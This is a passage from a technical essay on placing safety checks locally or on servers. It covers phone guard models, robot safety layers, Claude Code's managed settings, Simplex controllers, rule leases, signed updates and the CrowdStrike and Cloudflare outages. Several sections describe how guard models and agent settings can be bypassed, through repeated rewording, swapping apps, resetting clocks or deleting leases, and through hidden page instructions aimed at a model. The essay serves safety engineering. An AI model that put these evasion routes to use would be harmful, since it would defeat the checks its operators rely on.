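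The objection that owners can alter their devices is serious for rules that protect other people from the owner, such as a chatbot's refusal to help make a weapon. It is less serious for a limit on how hard a kitchen robot can grip, since few people want a robot that might break their fingers. Manufacturers can make changes harder by requiring signed software and adding hardware interlocks, but the owner has the device at home and can spend as long as he likes trying to get around them.

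Moors also discusses *fate-sharing*, the internet design principle that losing information about a component is acceptable if the component fails at the same time. When a robot's own computer runs the check, the robot and the check tend to fail together, whereas a check on a server can disappear while the robot is still moving. Fate-sharing is an advantage only if the motors stop when the computer crashes.

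### Personal data that stays on the device

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) present a filter for language models that run on phones. They argue that sending a user's messages to a guard model on a server would defeat the purpose of running the language model on the phone. This is right as long as the phone also generates the answer. If a server generates the answer, a local filter keeps private only the messages it blocks.

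Some organisations can only run safety checks locally. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment* records a decision for high-security sites that have no internet access, where no data may leave and the company's own cloud moderation service is unavailable.

The drawback of this privacy is that the developer of an offline filter on a million phones doesn't see the messages that the filter wrongly lets through. The phones could report the filter's version number and how often it blocks something, which would reveal little about any user, but that count wouldn't include the messages it missed. Users could volunteer examples, but those who wanted the harmful answer are unlikely to do so.

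Checking locally doesn't remove every privacy risk. SAFESHIELD logs its decisions so that people can investigate them later, and one published entry contains the full text of a request for help with a bomb. On a shared computer or a lost phone, a log like this could expose the conversations that local processing was supposed to keep private.

### How well small guard models work

A phone has less memory and computing power than a server, so the guard models that run on it have to be small. The published tests only partly support the usual objection that small guard models miss more.

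LiteLMGuard classifies each prompt as answerable or not before the language model receives it. Nakka and colleagues built it for models that developers have compressed for phones by storing their numbers less precisely, which can weaken the models' tendency to refuse. Three of the seven compressed models they tested answered more than 80% of harmful requests, even when undisguised. The filter has just 15 million parameters and correctly classified 97.75% of the prompts in the researchers' own test set.

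On two other sets, with 50 and 120 harmful instructions, the filter was right 94% of the time. The researchers tested plain requests and requests disguised with two known techniques. Since these sets contain only harmful instructions, the 94% doesn't measure how often the filter stops harmless ones. The filter came second among the guard models compared, about four percentage points behind ShieldGemma, which has several hundred times as many parameters. Its average delay on three phones (a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21) was about 135 ms.

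Microsoft compared two versions of Llama Guard 3 and chose the smaller one, with about a billion parameters. The smaller model missed 19% of the inappropriate content, while the version with eight billion missed 38%. But it also flagged three times as much harmless content, so it may just flag things more readily. A fair comparison would set both models to the same rate of false alarms. Microsoft lists the lack of advanced cloud-based checks as a drawback, but doesn't give figures for how much those checks would have caught.

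SAFESHIELD adds several checks to a language model with four billion parameters. In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, while the model alone blocked 69.0%. But it also blocked more of the harmless ones, 10.5% compared with 1.5%.

| Local check | Source | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | Nakka and colleagues | 94% | Under 3%, on the authors' own set | About 135 ms on phones |
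| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Microsoft | 81% | 0.61% | 20 ms (median) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | Microsoft | 62% | 0.2% | 70 ms (median) |
| SAFESHIELD | *SAFESHIELD* | 88.0% | 10.5% | 917 ms for one harmless question, including the answer |

The test sets and computers differ, so the table can't be used to rank these systems. It does suggest that size alone doesn't determine how much a guard model misses. The type of judgment also seems to matter. On its own set of 600 harder cases, SAFESHIELD handled 83% correctly overall but only 70% of those that required judging whether an answer was safe to release.

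Even a modest miss rate is a problem when someone keeps trying. If a guard model misses 19% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a person who words a request in five different ways has a 65% chance (1 − 0.81⁵) of getting through. With a miss rate of 6%, the chance is 27%. A provider that sees all five attempts on its server can suspend the account. An offline device could lock itself, but its owner may know how to reset it.

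If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that stops 88.0% of harmful requests and 10.5% of harmless ones will block about 119 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. Ordinary requests may be easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in the test, but false alarms would still lead many users to look for a way to switch the filter off.

Phone users can easily avoid LiteLMGuard, because the filter runs inside a chat app and anyone can install a different app without it. Nakka and colleagues worry about a casual user who downloads a compromised model, notices that it answers everything and gradually asks for more harmful things. The filter may well help such a user early on, but it can do little against someone who sets out to avoid it. A decision made on the device also has to be enforced to be useful. When SAFESHIELD recorded its rejections of incoming requests without acting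 on them, the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

Guard models also go out of date as people invent new ways of disguising requests. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't learn continuously and may misjudge prompts unlike those in its training data. The filter is at least easy to replace. Its 15 million parameters take up 30 MB at two bytes each, which a phone can download in 24 seconds over a 10-megabit connection. At one of Microsoft's disconnected sites, someone would have to bring the new filter in by hand.

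None of these guard models would suit emergency braking. A car at 30 m/s travels 4 m in the 135 ms that LiteLMGuard needs, which is not much better than the 6 m it would travel during a 200 ms wait for a server. Keeping a rule on the device makes it fast only if the check is simple, such as a limit on speed or force.

### What Google leaves to the robot's developer

*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that runs on a two-armed robot and works without a network. The model turns instructions and camera images into movements, for example to fold clothes. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor, which serves the same purpose.

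Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends connecting the model to two other safety layers. A reasoning model handles *semantic safety*, which concerns the meaning of an action, such as leaving a hot pan where a child can reach it. Controllers made for the particular robot prevent collisions and limit force. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) adds safety mechanisms built for the specific hardware.

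The controllers and hardware mechanisms can sit on the robot. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that developers get the current reasoning model through an API, so the robot has to contact Google's service. The 2025 launch similarly handled semantic safety through Google's Live API. Because the acting component is local, a robot that loses its connection can keep moving within its force limits, but without the layer that can identify why the pan shouldn't be there. While connected, a household robot that uses this layer sends pictures of the home to Google. One of the recommended safety layers therefore lacks two of the main advantages of running locally, offline operation and privacy.

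According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the reasoning model can halt a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and let it resume once the area is clear. But a decision to stop before someone gets hurt may be too urgent to wait for a server. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described the equivalent feature of the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms for ER 2 also prohibit using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Read literally, this rules out many places where a robot arm works near people. A developer can use ER 2 as an additional safeguard but shouldn't depend on it to prevent injuries.

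That leaves the developer to supply suitable controllers and hardware mechanisms. Parada also advises testing the complete system and looking for weaknesses at every level. Google DeepMind evaluated the 2026 on-device model mainly on stationary robots with two arms and excluded the risks of mobile robots, so a developer who puts the arms on wheels needs new tests. A developer who adapts the model to a new robot or task also needs them. Adaptation can take fewer than 200 examples, but it changes the weights, so the collision rates that Google measured may no longer apply.

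The developer also has to decide what the robot does when it can't reach the reasoning model. Stopping whenever the connection drops would lose much of the benefit of running the acting component locally, but carrying on as usual would leave the robot with no check on what its actions mean. Neither of Google's on-device model cards specifies which it should do.

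## Split designs, and what a device does when its rules are out of date

A household robot that has lost contact with Google's reasoning model still obeys its force limits. Its developer has therefore split the safety rules between a server and the device, perhaps without setting out to. Designers who split them on purpose have three main options:

- A central service writes the rules, and each device applies them from a local copy.
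- The device makes a first check, and the central service gives the verdict.
- The device has a simple safety controller that stays the same while engineers replace the complex controller it guards.

The split designs suit different hazards, and the device behaves differently under each when the connection fails. One product can use all of them for different rules.

### Central rules applied from a local copy

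The delivery robots' school rule works this way, since the company draws the map and each robot checks its route against its own copy. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes the same division for a company's software agents. A *control plane*, which the agents cannot alter, holds the rules and sends them to *sidecars*, programs that each run next to one agent. The control plane takes no part in individual decisions. When an agent tries to use a tool, open a file or send a message, the steps are these:

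1. The sidecar intercepts the action.
2. A classifier in the sidecar looks at the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk, and chooses one of two checks.
3. For clear-cut cases, a program applies fixed rules, such as which tools this agent may use. For cases that depend on purpose, a further engine considers what the user wanted, the current task and the agent's recent actions.
4. The sidecar allows the action, removes sensitive data from it, blocks it or asks a person, and records the decision.

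The purpose check exists because fixed rules are too coarse to prevent some leaks. An agent may have permission to contact both a health app and a restaurant-booking service, but it should send the user's medical details only to the health app.

This division suits rules that change over hours or days but that the device has to apply quickly or very often. An agent that makes a thousand tool calls an hour doesn't have to query a central server for each one. It can also keep working if that server fails, although its local copy of the rules isn't updated during the failure. The sidecar design doesn't specify what a sidecar should do when it can't reach the control plane. It is also a reference design without measurements, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could mislead the sidecar by manipulating the context that the agent supplies.

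Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has detailed rules for this situation. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains how an organisation can control the agent on all its programmers' computers. An administrator writes the settings in a web console, for example to ban certain commands. Each copy of Claude Code fetches the settings at startup and checks for new ones every hour during a session. It also stores them, so at the next startup it can apply most of them immediately while it fetches the latest settings in the background.

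| What goes wrong | Default behaviour | With the fail-closed startup option |
|---|---|---|
| The fetch at startup fails, and there is a stored copy | Runs on the stored copy and shows a warning | Exits |
| The fetch at startup fails, and there is no stored copy | Runs without the central settings and shows a warning | Exits |
| An hourly update fails during a session | Session continues | Session continues |

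Even when nothing fails, a new user may start without the rules for a moment. When a programmer signs in for the first time, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings, then opens the session even if they haven't arrived. An administrator can prevent this by installing the fail-closed option on the computer beforehand.

Claude Code immediately applies any command bans in the stored copy, but it waits for the server to confirm the stored network proxies, server addresses and login credentials before using them. Otherwise an old or altered address could divert the request that would correct it. Other designers could adopt this distinction, because an outdated address can cut a device off from every later correction, whereas an outdated ban usually causes some inconvenience.

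By default, the stored copy can be any age. But Anthropic can require an organisation's settings before a session starts, and then Claude Code needs either fresh settings or a "recent cached copy". This works like a *lease*, a time limit on a set of rules, after which the instance must renew them or restrict itself. The documentation doesn't specify how recent the cached copy must be.

The missing limit matters less here than it would on a robot, because Claude's models run on servers and a laptop without a connection can't use them. A session that can reach a model but doesn't fetch the settings is worse, and a programmer can cause this by pointing Claude Code at a different provider. The settings protect an organisation from carelessness better than from a determined employee. Anthropic calls them "not a security boundary", because a user can bypass them without administrator rights on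 a computer that the organisation doesn't manage.

A new rule can also reach a device without taking effect. Anthropic's *Managed settings* warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout, and that some changes apply only at the next launch.

### A local first check and a central verdict

Google's Chrome browser divides the work differently to detect tech support scams, web pages that try to convince people that their computer is infected so that they pay for useless help. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe the process:

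1. A page does something typical of these scams, such as taking control of the keyboard, which triggers the check.
2. Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's device, and asks it for signals such as the intent of the page.
3. Chrome sends the signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site and reaches the final verdict. If the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning.

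Neither the browser nor the server could do this well alone. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, according to Bawa and colleagues, so it may disappear before Google's crawlers, which visit pages automatically, find it. A list of known scams would be out of date almost as soon as it reached the browser. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and show the scam only to real visitors. The browser has access to the page the victim sees, but it lacks information about the site that the server has.

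Because Google makes the verdicts centrally, it can also change how Safe Browsing weighs the signals without waiting for anyone to update, but a better local model still has to reach every device.

The router described by Yavatkar and colleagues had to consult the server after every local "yes", whereas Chrome runs its language model only when a trigger fires. This saves computing power, but a scammer who avoids the triggers also avoids the model. Bawa and colleagues mention two other kinds of attack that Google is studying: instructions hidden in the page to mislead the model, and tricks with timing. They don't report how many scams the system catches or how often it warns people about harmless pages.

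Privacy limits the system as well. Chrome sends the signals only for people who have turned on a setting called Enhanced Protection. Other users benefit indirectly when Google adds newly discovered sites to its blocklists.

This division suits hazards that the device sees first but can't judge alone, if there is time to wait for an answer. A scam usually leaves enough time, because the victim still has to call a number or hand over money. Losing the connection also removes most of the danger, since the scam page arrives over the same connection. A car in a junction doesn't have that time, and it is still in danger if it loses the connection. Waymo's cars had this problem when they waited for remote confirmation during the San Francisco power cut.

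### A fixed safety controller under a replaceable one

When a hazard leaves no time to ask anyone, the device needs a check that works alone. If that check is simple and stays the same, engineers can change everything above it with much less risk. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) opens with anecdotes about factories whose staff were afraid to improve their own software. In one, a research department finds a way to raise a plant's yield that needs only minor changes to the control programs. The line manager refuses because the technician who wrote the programs has left and the last attempt to modify them stopped the whole process.

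The usual protection, running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote, doesn't help here. Sha and colleagues call the problem the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new version is. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third.

Simplex instead combines two different controllers. The complex controller does the normal work, and nobody has to prove it safe. The safety controller is simple enough to verify. A *decision module*, which engineers also verify, chooses which one controls the machine. The two controllers can produce different outputs, as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits.

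#### The switching rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions behind the rule. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is *recoverable* if the safety controller, taking over from that state, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A delivery robot moving at 2 m/s towards a wall half a metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything. But it needs 1 m to stop, so the state isn't recoverable. The decision module has to hand control to the safety controller before the machine leaves the recoverable states.

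A common method is to leave a margin for how far the state can change before the next check. Suppose the robot's decision module checks every τ = 0.1 seconds, the robot can accelerate at up to a = 1 m/s², and it brakes at b = 2 m/s². At a speed v, the complex controller may stay in charge if the distance to the wall is at least

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)² / 2b.

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 2 m/s the total is 0.2 + 0.005 + 1.1025, or about 1.31 m. At any greater distance, the robot can still stop even after the worst possible command. At a shorter distance, the safety controller takes over and brakes.

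The system rejects a command that might lead to instability and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt" (Sha 2008, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*), so the decision module never has to judge whether the complex controller's plan is a good one. This makes the approach attractive for learned controllers, which are very hard to verify. Sha applies the same reasoning to hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify a patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

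His example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The new controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the old one could handle.

The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as the robot had slowed enough, the complex controller might accelerate again and trigger another takeover a moment later. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore uses a *dwell time*, a minimum period under the safety controller in which the system can settle.

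#### Replacing a controller while the machine runs

Sha and colleagues designed the replacement to happen in stages. The new controller starts and receives the same inputs as the old one, but the system monitors its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system turns off the old controller and starts using the new one's output. When engineers replace several parts at once and one replacement fails, the system can return to the old parts automatically.

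The researchers built a demonstration in which a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) later applied the method to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing.

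The delivery company benefits because requalifying a new controller costs less. The controller needs full tests of whether it delivers parcels and follows the street rules, but the guarantee that the device won't hit a wall comes from the parts that haven't changed.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) emphasises that the guarantee depends on the safety controller and the decision module running correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, a crash of that system stops all three at once and leaves the robot unprotected. Sha suggests putting the safety controller on a separate programmable chip, where such crashes cannot affect it.

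The guarantee also holds only if the machine behaves as its designers expected. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop, but the decision module still waits until the wall is 1.31 m away. The robot then hits the wall at more than 1 m/s. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this kind of physical failure with a monitor that can trigger the switch when the machine's behaviour becomes too uncertain, and a safety controller that tolerates such failures.

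For a robot and a wall, the recoverable states follow from one formula. They are much harder to work out for a humanoid robot carrying a tray. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this difficulty as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The safety controller interferes all the time if the designers underestimate the recoverable region, and the machine isn't safe if they overestimate it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces much of the advance proof with checks while the machine runs. Designs of this kind test a proposed sequence of commands before using it, and return to a stored safe sequence if the test takes too long.

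Finally, Simplex covers only hazards that engineers can express as measurable states, such as distance, speed or temperature. It can keep a robot arm from hitting a child, but it can't detect that a hot pan is within the child's reach. It suits fast physical hazards whose physics won't change, and the rules for these rarely need revising anyway.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

All three divisions can leave a device without a valid verdict if the server doesn't respond, the rules are unreadable or the lease has expired. A device *fails closed* if it then blocks the action, and *fails open* if it allows it. When Claude Code can't fetch its settings, it fails closed if it exits and fails open if it starts without them. Exiting is annoying, but a programming tool that won't start rarely hurts anyone.

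Suppose a delivery robot loses its last valid verdict halfway across a road. Blocking its next movement leaves it standing in traffic, which may be the worst thing it can do. Allowing the movement gets it to the pavement, but without the check its designers wanted. "Fail closed" has a clear meaning for a single action, but it doesn't specify which state of the whole machine is safe, because standing still is also an action.

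The designer should therefore choose a *safe fallback* for each situation, meaning a simple behaviour that the instance can carry out without help. On the pavement, the robot could move to the edge and stop. On a crossing, it could continue to the far side at walking pace, braking for obstacles, and stop there. An aircraft can't stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The Abbott pacemakers similarly kept pacing at 67 beats per minute during their firmware update. Sha and colleagues made the safety controller optional because a machine needs one only if it could cause harm when it fails.

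The same ambiguity occurs in pure software. Anthropic's Claude Code treats most unreadable restrictions as if the administrator had chosen the strictest value. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it also ignores the list of permitted ones, so that no permission applies without its accompanying ban. But one setting switches off all *hooks*, scripts that run automatically and that an organisation may use to audit the agent's work. Claude Code discards this setting if it is unreadable, because assuming the strict value would switch off those audits. It also discards an unreadable value for the setting that stops sessions when the sandbox (the protected area in which the agent runs commands) is unavailable, because one typing error could otherwise stop every session in the organisation.

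An attacker who jams the robots' signal can disable the rules if the robots fail open, or halt the whole fleet if they fail closed. A fallback with limited movement and local braking gives the attacker less to gain.

### How long a lease should last

A lease determines when the fallback begins. Suppose each delivery robot has a six-hour lease on its street map and renews it continuously while online. A robot that loses its signal at noon keeps using the map until 6 p.m. and then stops making deliveries. If the company withdraws the map during the outage, the robot uses the withdrawn map for at most six hours.

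The cost of the lease depends on how long outages last. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours, the probability that an outage outlasts a lease of L hours is e^(−L/2). An exponential outage that has already lasted L hours still has 2 hours to go on average, however long L is. The expected loss of function per outage is therefore

2e^(−L/2) hours.

The rest of the average outage, 2 − 2e^(−L/2) hours, is time in which the robot works from its stored map.

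| Lease | Outages that outlast it | Average function lost per outage | Average time on the stored map | Longest possible use of a withdrawn map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 120 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 61% | 73 minutes | 47 minutes | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 5% | 6 minutes | 114 minutes | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.0006% | Less than a second | 120 minutes | 24 hours |

Extending the lease from one hour to six keeps the device working for 67 more minutes per outage. Extending it from six hours to 24 adds only six more minutes, but quadruples the longest time the device could use a withdrawn map.

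Whether those six minutes are worth it depends on how often the company withdraws a map and how much harm an outdated one does. Suppose the company urgently withdraws a map once every 100 days, or 2,400 hours, on average. After t hours offline, the chance that a robot's map is no longer valid is about t/2,400. Let an hour of driving on a withdrawn map be k times as bad as an hour of lost deliveries. Continuing is worthwhile as long as k × t/2,400 is less than 1, so the best lease is about 2,400/k hours. With k = 100 it is 24 hours, and with k = 1,000 it is 2.4 hours. The average length of an outage affects how much delivery time is lost under the lease, but not when a robot that is already offline should stop.

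The result supports giving each rule its own lease. "Brake for people" needs no lease, because nobody will withdraw it. An ordinary street map might have a lease of a day, and permission to enter a street near a gas leak might have one of only a few minutes. Planned changes don't require short leases if the company sends them out early enough. It could send the school map the evening before, set to take effect at eight o'clock. If it sends the map at seven that morning, the old map's lease must be an hour or less to ensure that no offline robot is still using it when the restriction begins.

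The exponential assumption can be badly wrong. If 95% of outages average half an hour and the other 5%, in cellars and remote districts, average 30.5 hours, the overall mean is still two hours. But if each group is exponential, a device with a six-hour lease loses an average of 75 minutes of function per outage instead of six minutes, and even with a 24-hour lease it loses 42 minutes. The company should calculate the loss from its own outage records, particularly those of the longest outages.

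The expected loss also depends on how often robots renew their leases. If they renew a one-hour lease only once an hour, which is how often Claude Code checks for new settings, a robot has half an hour left on average when an outage begins. The expected loss then rises from 73 minutes with continuous renewal to 94. A lease should therefore be several times as long as the interval between renewals.

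A regional outage starts the same countdown on every robot it affects. If 2,000 robots lose their signal at noon, all their leases run out at six. A fallback that works well for one robot may block the pavements when hundreds use it at once. The robots could start for home early enough to arrive while their rules are still valid. After the leases expire, they could also keep a reduced service, for example on streets that the company hardly ever closes.

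Leases also make the owner of a device dependent on the provider again. If the provider goes bankrupt and its servers shut down permanently, every instance falls back within L hours and stays there, much as Moxie would have done without OpenMoxie. A manufacturer that sells durable products could reduce this risk by arranging for someone else to issue renewals if it closes.

A lease also needs a reliable clock. If the device compares the expiry time with an ordinary clock, its owner can extend the lease by setting the clock back. A counter that measures the time since the last renewal is harder to manipulate, but it has to keep its value through a restart. Anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model can delete the lease.

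## How an update can itself do harm

A lease pushes devices to fetch new rules quickly, which helps only if the new rules are better than the old ones. Suppose every delivery robot receives a new street map at seven in the morning. Three different things could be wrong with it:

- An attacker forged it, or sent out an old map again.
- The company made it, but drew the school area on the wrong side of the road.
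- The company signed it and sent it, but somebody had deliberately put something harmful in it.

Cryptographic checks are very good at stopping forged and outdated maps, but they don't stop mistakes or sabotage, because in those cases the map comes from the company itself.

### Forged and outdated updates

Before sending out a map, the company computes a *hash* for each file, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the hashes in a *manifest* and signs the manifest with a secret key. Each robot has the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If an attacker moves a street on the map, the file no longer matches its hash, and if he also changes the hash in the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

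These checks establish who made the map and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is the latest one. Last year's map still has a valid signature, so an attacker who kept a copy could send it to the robots again. The manifest therefore needs some further entries:

- A *sequence number* goes up with every release, and the robot refuses any map whose number isn't higher than that of the map it has.
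- An *expiry date* limits how long an attacker can keep a robot on an old map by blocking newer ones.
- A *key identifier* names the key that signed the manifest, so that the robot can refuse a key the company has revoked, for example after a theft.
- *Compatibility data* state which software the map works with.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much these entries add. They ran an offline assistant on a Raspberry Pi. It drew its answers from a *knowledge pack*, a signed bundle of documents with a search index. The pack held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. They gave the device a valid new pack, nine attacks and a poisoned pack. One program checked only the hashes and whether any trusted key had signed the manifest. A layered program also checked the sequence number, expiry date, revocation and compatibility.

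| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
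| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed pack with poisoned content | Accepted | Accepted |

Signature and hash checks alone therefore accepted six of the nine attacks. The layered program rejected all nine and took a median of 4.55 ms, compared with 4.53 ms for those checks alone. Computing the search data for the passages took the same device almost 29 minutes, so it makes sense for the publisher to build and sign packs elsewhere and for the device only to check them.

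The pack that names the wrong key is in the test because of a bug in the researchers' own program. Their first version accepted a signature from any trusted key, including the revoked one, but looked up the revocation status of whichever key the manifest named. Anyone with the revoked key could get past it by naming the current key. They found the bug during review, corrected it and repeated the tests. Even people who specialise in this problem can make such a mistake, which is a good reason to use an established design instead of inventing one. (The authors' company sells related software, but they have published their code and data.)

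The layered checks also depend on conditions that the study did not test. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number, and the device must save the new number reliably even if it crashes during installation. The expiry check, like a lease, needs a trustworthy clock. Without one, the device can still refuse older packs, but it can't tell whether somebody is withholding newer ones.

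#### Dividing the signing between several keys

All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't have the current signing key. If one key signs everything, whoever steals it can send any map to any robot. The Update Framework (TUF), which began as university research around 2010, assumes that attackers will get hold of some keys sooner or later, and divides the signing between four roles:

- The *root* role lists the valid keys for all roles and can replace them. Its keys stay offline.
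- The *targets* role signs the hashes of the files themselves.
- The *snapshot* role signs a list of the current version numbers, so that an attacker can't combine old and new parts.
- The *timestamp* role frequently signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. Its key has to be online.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online. A thief could use it to hide a new map from the robots for a while, but not to forge one, because the robots also require the snapshot and targets signatures. A role can require signatures from several keyholders, such as three of five, which is especially sensible for the root role.

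Uptane adapts this design to vehicles, in which many small computers control parts such as the brakes and locks. It uses two servers. One holds all the approved software, which the manufacturer signs with keys that it can keep offline. The other, the *director*, is online and specifies which versions each car should install. The car's computers install a file only if the signed information from both servers matches. An attacker who takes over the director can select the wrong approved files for a car but can't add new ones.

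This would suit the delivery company well, because it needs an online server to decide which robots receive a new map first but doesn't need that server to be able to create maps.

### Genuine updates with a mistake

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. According to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024), new versions of the sensor went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out files of patterns that describe new kinds of attack, which had to arrive quickly and were not released in stages.

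On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault back to February:

1. A new version of the sensor included a template for patterns with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. In the tests and in the first pattern files that used the template, the last field accepted anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
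3. The July file required a particular match in the last field. The program that validated new files assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and approved it.
4. The sensors tried to read the 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that a CrowdStrike update affected millions of Windows devices. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of the sensors were back online ten days later.

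CrowdStrike says in the same report that such a file "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". The distinction is accurate but did not prevent the harm, because what a program does depends on its data as well as its code. The fault resembles the mismatch between the robots' map check and a controller that plots fewer points. In both cases, the two parts seemed to work together until a change in one exposed the difference. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed through five months and several successful releases, so those releases were weak evidence that the next file would be safe.

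The crashes were harder to fix because the sensor loads early while Windows starts, so that malicious software can't start first. A computer that crashes at that stage may not stay on long enough to download a correction. The same could happen to a robot that reads its safety rules before it connects to the network.

CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The company now also tests each new file in the program that will read it and releases pattern files in stages. Customers can choose where and when to install them.

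#### Cloudflare's bot filter

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model uses a file that lists the traits to examine. Because bot operators change their methods quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network at once.

Cloudflare's failure of 18 November 2025 began when a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 for which the software had reserved memory. The newer version of Cloudflare's software stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' websites got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away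 many real people. Neither version went back to the previous file, which had worked minutes earlier.

Cloudflare rolled out the database change gradually. Until it had reached every machine in the database cluster, each new file could be good or bad, depending on which machine produced it, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down too. Staging a change is therefore not enough if its output goes everywhere at once, and here the staging even made the fault harder to find.

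The first errors appeared at 11:28. At 14:24 the engineers stopped distributing new files and finished testing an old one, and by 14:30 that file was in place worldwide and most traffic had recovered. Delivery took six minutes, after almost three hours of diagnosis and preparation.

Switching something off is also an update, and it can have consequences that nobody has tested. After an earlier outage, Cloudflare promised, among other remedies, to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and to build more global kill switches, which can turn off a feature everywhere. On 5 December, a kill switch contributed to the next outage. Cloudflare was changing how it reads incoming requests to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used web technology. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the fix caused an error in an internal testing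 tool, and when the team switched the tool off globally, 28% of the company's web traffic was affected for 25 minutes.

InfoQ (2026) reported that Cloudflare then decided to release configuration changes in phases, with checks and automatic rollback, as it already did with software. Cloudflare (2026) attributes an outage on 20 February to a change made as part of this work, which automated the removal of customers' internet addresses. Staff had previously done this by hand, and the change was meant to make a risky process safer. Cloudflare announced on 1 May that the programme was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026).

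### Running new rules beside the old ones

Most mistakes in safety rules don't crash anything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. A language model compares each request and each answer with written lists of what the agent may and may not do, for example to keep a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice. In one test, adding a list of forbidden requests to a list of permitted ones raised the share of unacceptable messages the filter stopped from 95.3% to 98.0%, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages it blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. A company that tracked only the first figure would have considered the change an improvement.

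Uber tries to catch such mistakes before they affect customers. The procedure has these steps:

1. Someone copies the current rules and edits the copy. Nobody edits the rules in use.
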